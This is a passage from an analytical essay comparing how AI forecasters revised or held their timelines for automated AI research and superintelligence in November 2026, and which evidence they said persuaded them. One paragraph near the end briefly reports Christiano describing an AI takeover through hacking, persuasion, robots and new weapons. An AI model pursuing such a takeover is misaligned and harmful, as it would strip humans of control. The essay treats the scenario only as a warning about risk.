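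He gave some of his reasons in a public lecture that month. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he pointed to faster progress over the past year, above all in mathematics. He said AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way, though he added that it is messier and depends more on computing power. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but those two differences matter a good deal, since an AI can check a proof without waiting for a training run.

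Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The interview therefore does not show that Christiano has moved to Yudkowsky's side, but the earlier superintelligence arrives, the more likely the takeoff is to count as fast by Christiano's own test.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the many new forecasts. He asked why anyone had needed METR's report when the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. In his view, people who changed their forecasts a lot in November were correcting an earlier failure to respond. He has a point, but the companies profit from appearing to move fast, so an outside check is better evidence than another announcement from them. METR's own people didn't expect the result either, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

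### Those who did not move

On the day Lifland and colleagues published their new dates, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation founded on nearly the opposite expectation. Kapoor and colleagues think AI abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Starting from that delay, they ask which trials or rules could be made faster.

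Narayanan and Kapoor's position is mostly about AI's impact, while METR measured capability, so the report gave them little reason to abandon it. A year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing product should not make them less so. They also declined to write concrete scenarios, which they consider meaningful only within the other side's way of thinking. Their stance is consistent, but it leaves critics with few early tests. The clearest tests Narayanan and Kapoor accept, AI that improves itself or matches top experts at everything, would come late.

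In 2025 they saw no need to say much about self-improvement, because better technical design couldn't remove limits outside the AI, but measuring progress towards self-improvement is now the first item on Kapoor and colleagues' research agenda. They see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can mark and open-ended ones, and cite an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models, which could give both sides evidence sooner than waiting for society to change would.

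Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier study of explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo about capability itself. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion from 27 November, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will enter a long, rapid loop of software improvement on a fixed stock of computers, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high confidence. Sceptics could also cite OpenAI's more modest figures, published the same month.

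### What people said had persuaded them

| Person | Public position in November 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Fully automated AI research moved forward to 2027 | METR's measurement |
| Cotra | Much shorter timelines now plausible | METR's measurement |
| Davidson | Automation sooner, an explosion moderately more likely | METR's measurement, applied to each step of the loop |
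| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Faster progress, especially in mathematics |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Gradual effects on society, as before | Slow institutions and failures on open-ended tasks |
| Erdil | 10–20% for a software loop within three years | Too little evidence for the loop |

Nearly all the reasons people gave for changing their forecasts were measurements and observed results. None of them credited a new list of mechanisms or a new story. Lists came mainly from people who kept their forecasts and named the obstacles they still expect to matter. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide, because someone who has spent years imagining an intelligence explosion may need less data to believe that one is starting.

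The older methods still helped people to interpret the measurements. Lifland and colleagues could say that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* only because that story included dates and numbers. Davidson needed a chain of steps before he could ask which of them a doubled pace supported. Christiano also described a concrete takeover, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) summarise in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* as involving hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. He used it to explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, not how soon it might arrive.

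The disputants now disagree widely about the coming year, a kind of disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky could hardly find in 2021. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on a major online store and fold laundry at about human speed. Suppose one forecaster gives fully automated AI research a 55% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the first gains about two and a half bits of credit over the second, and if it doesn't, the second gains one bit over the first. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano could have gained only about an eighth of a bit.
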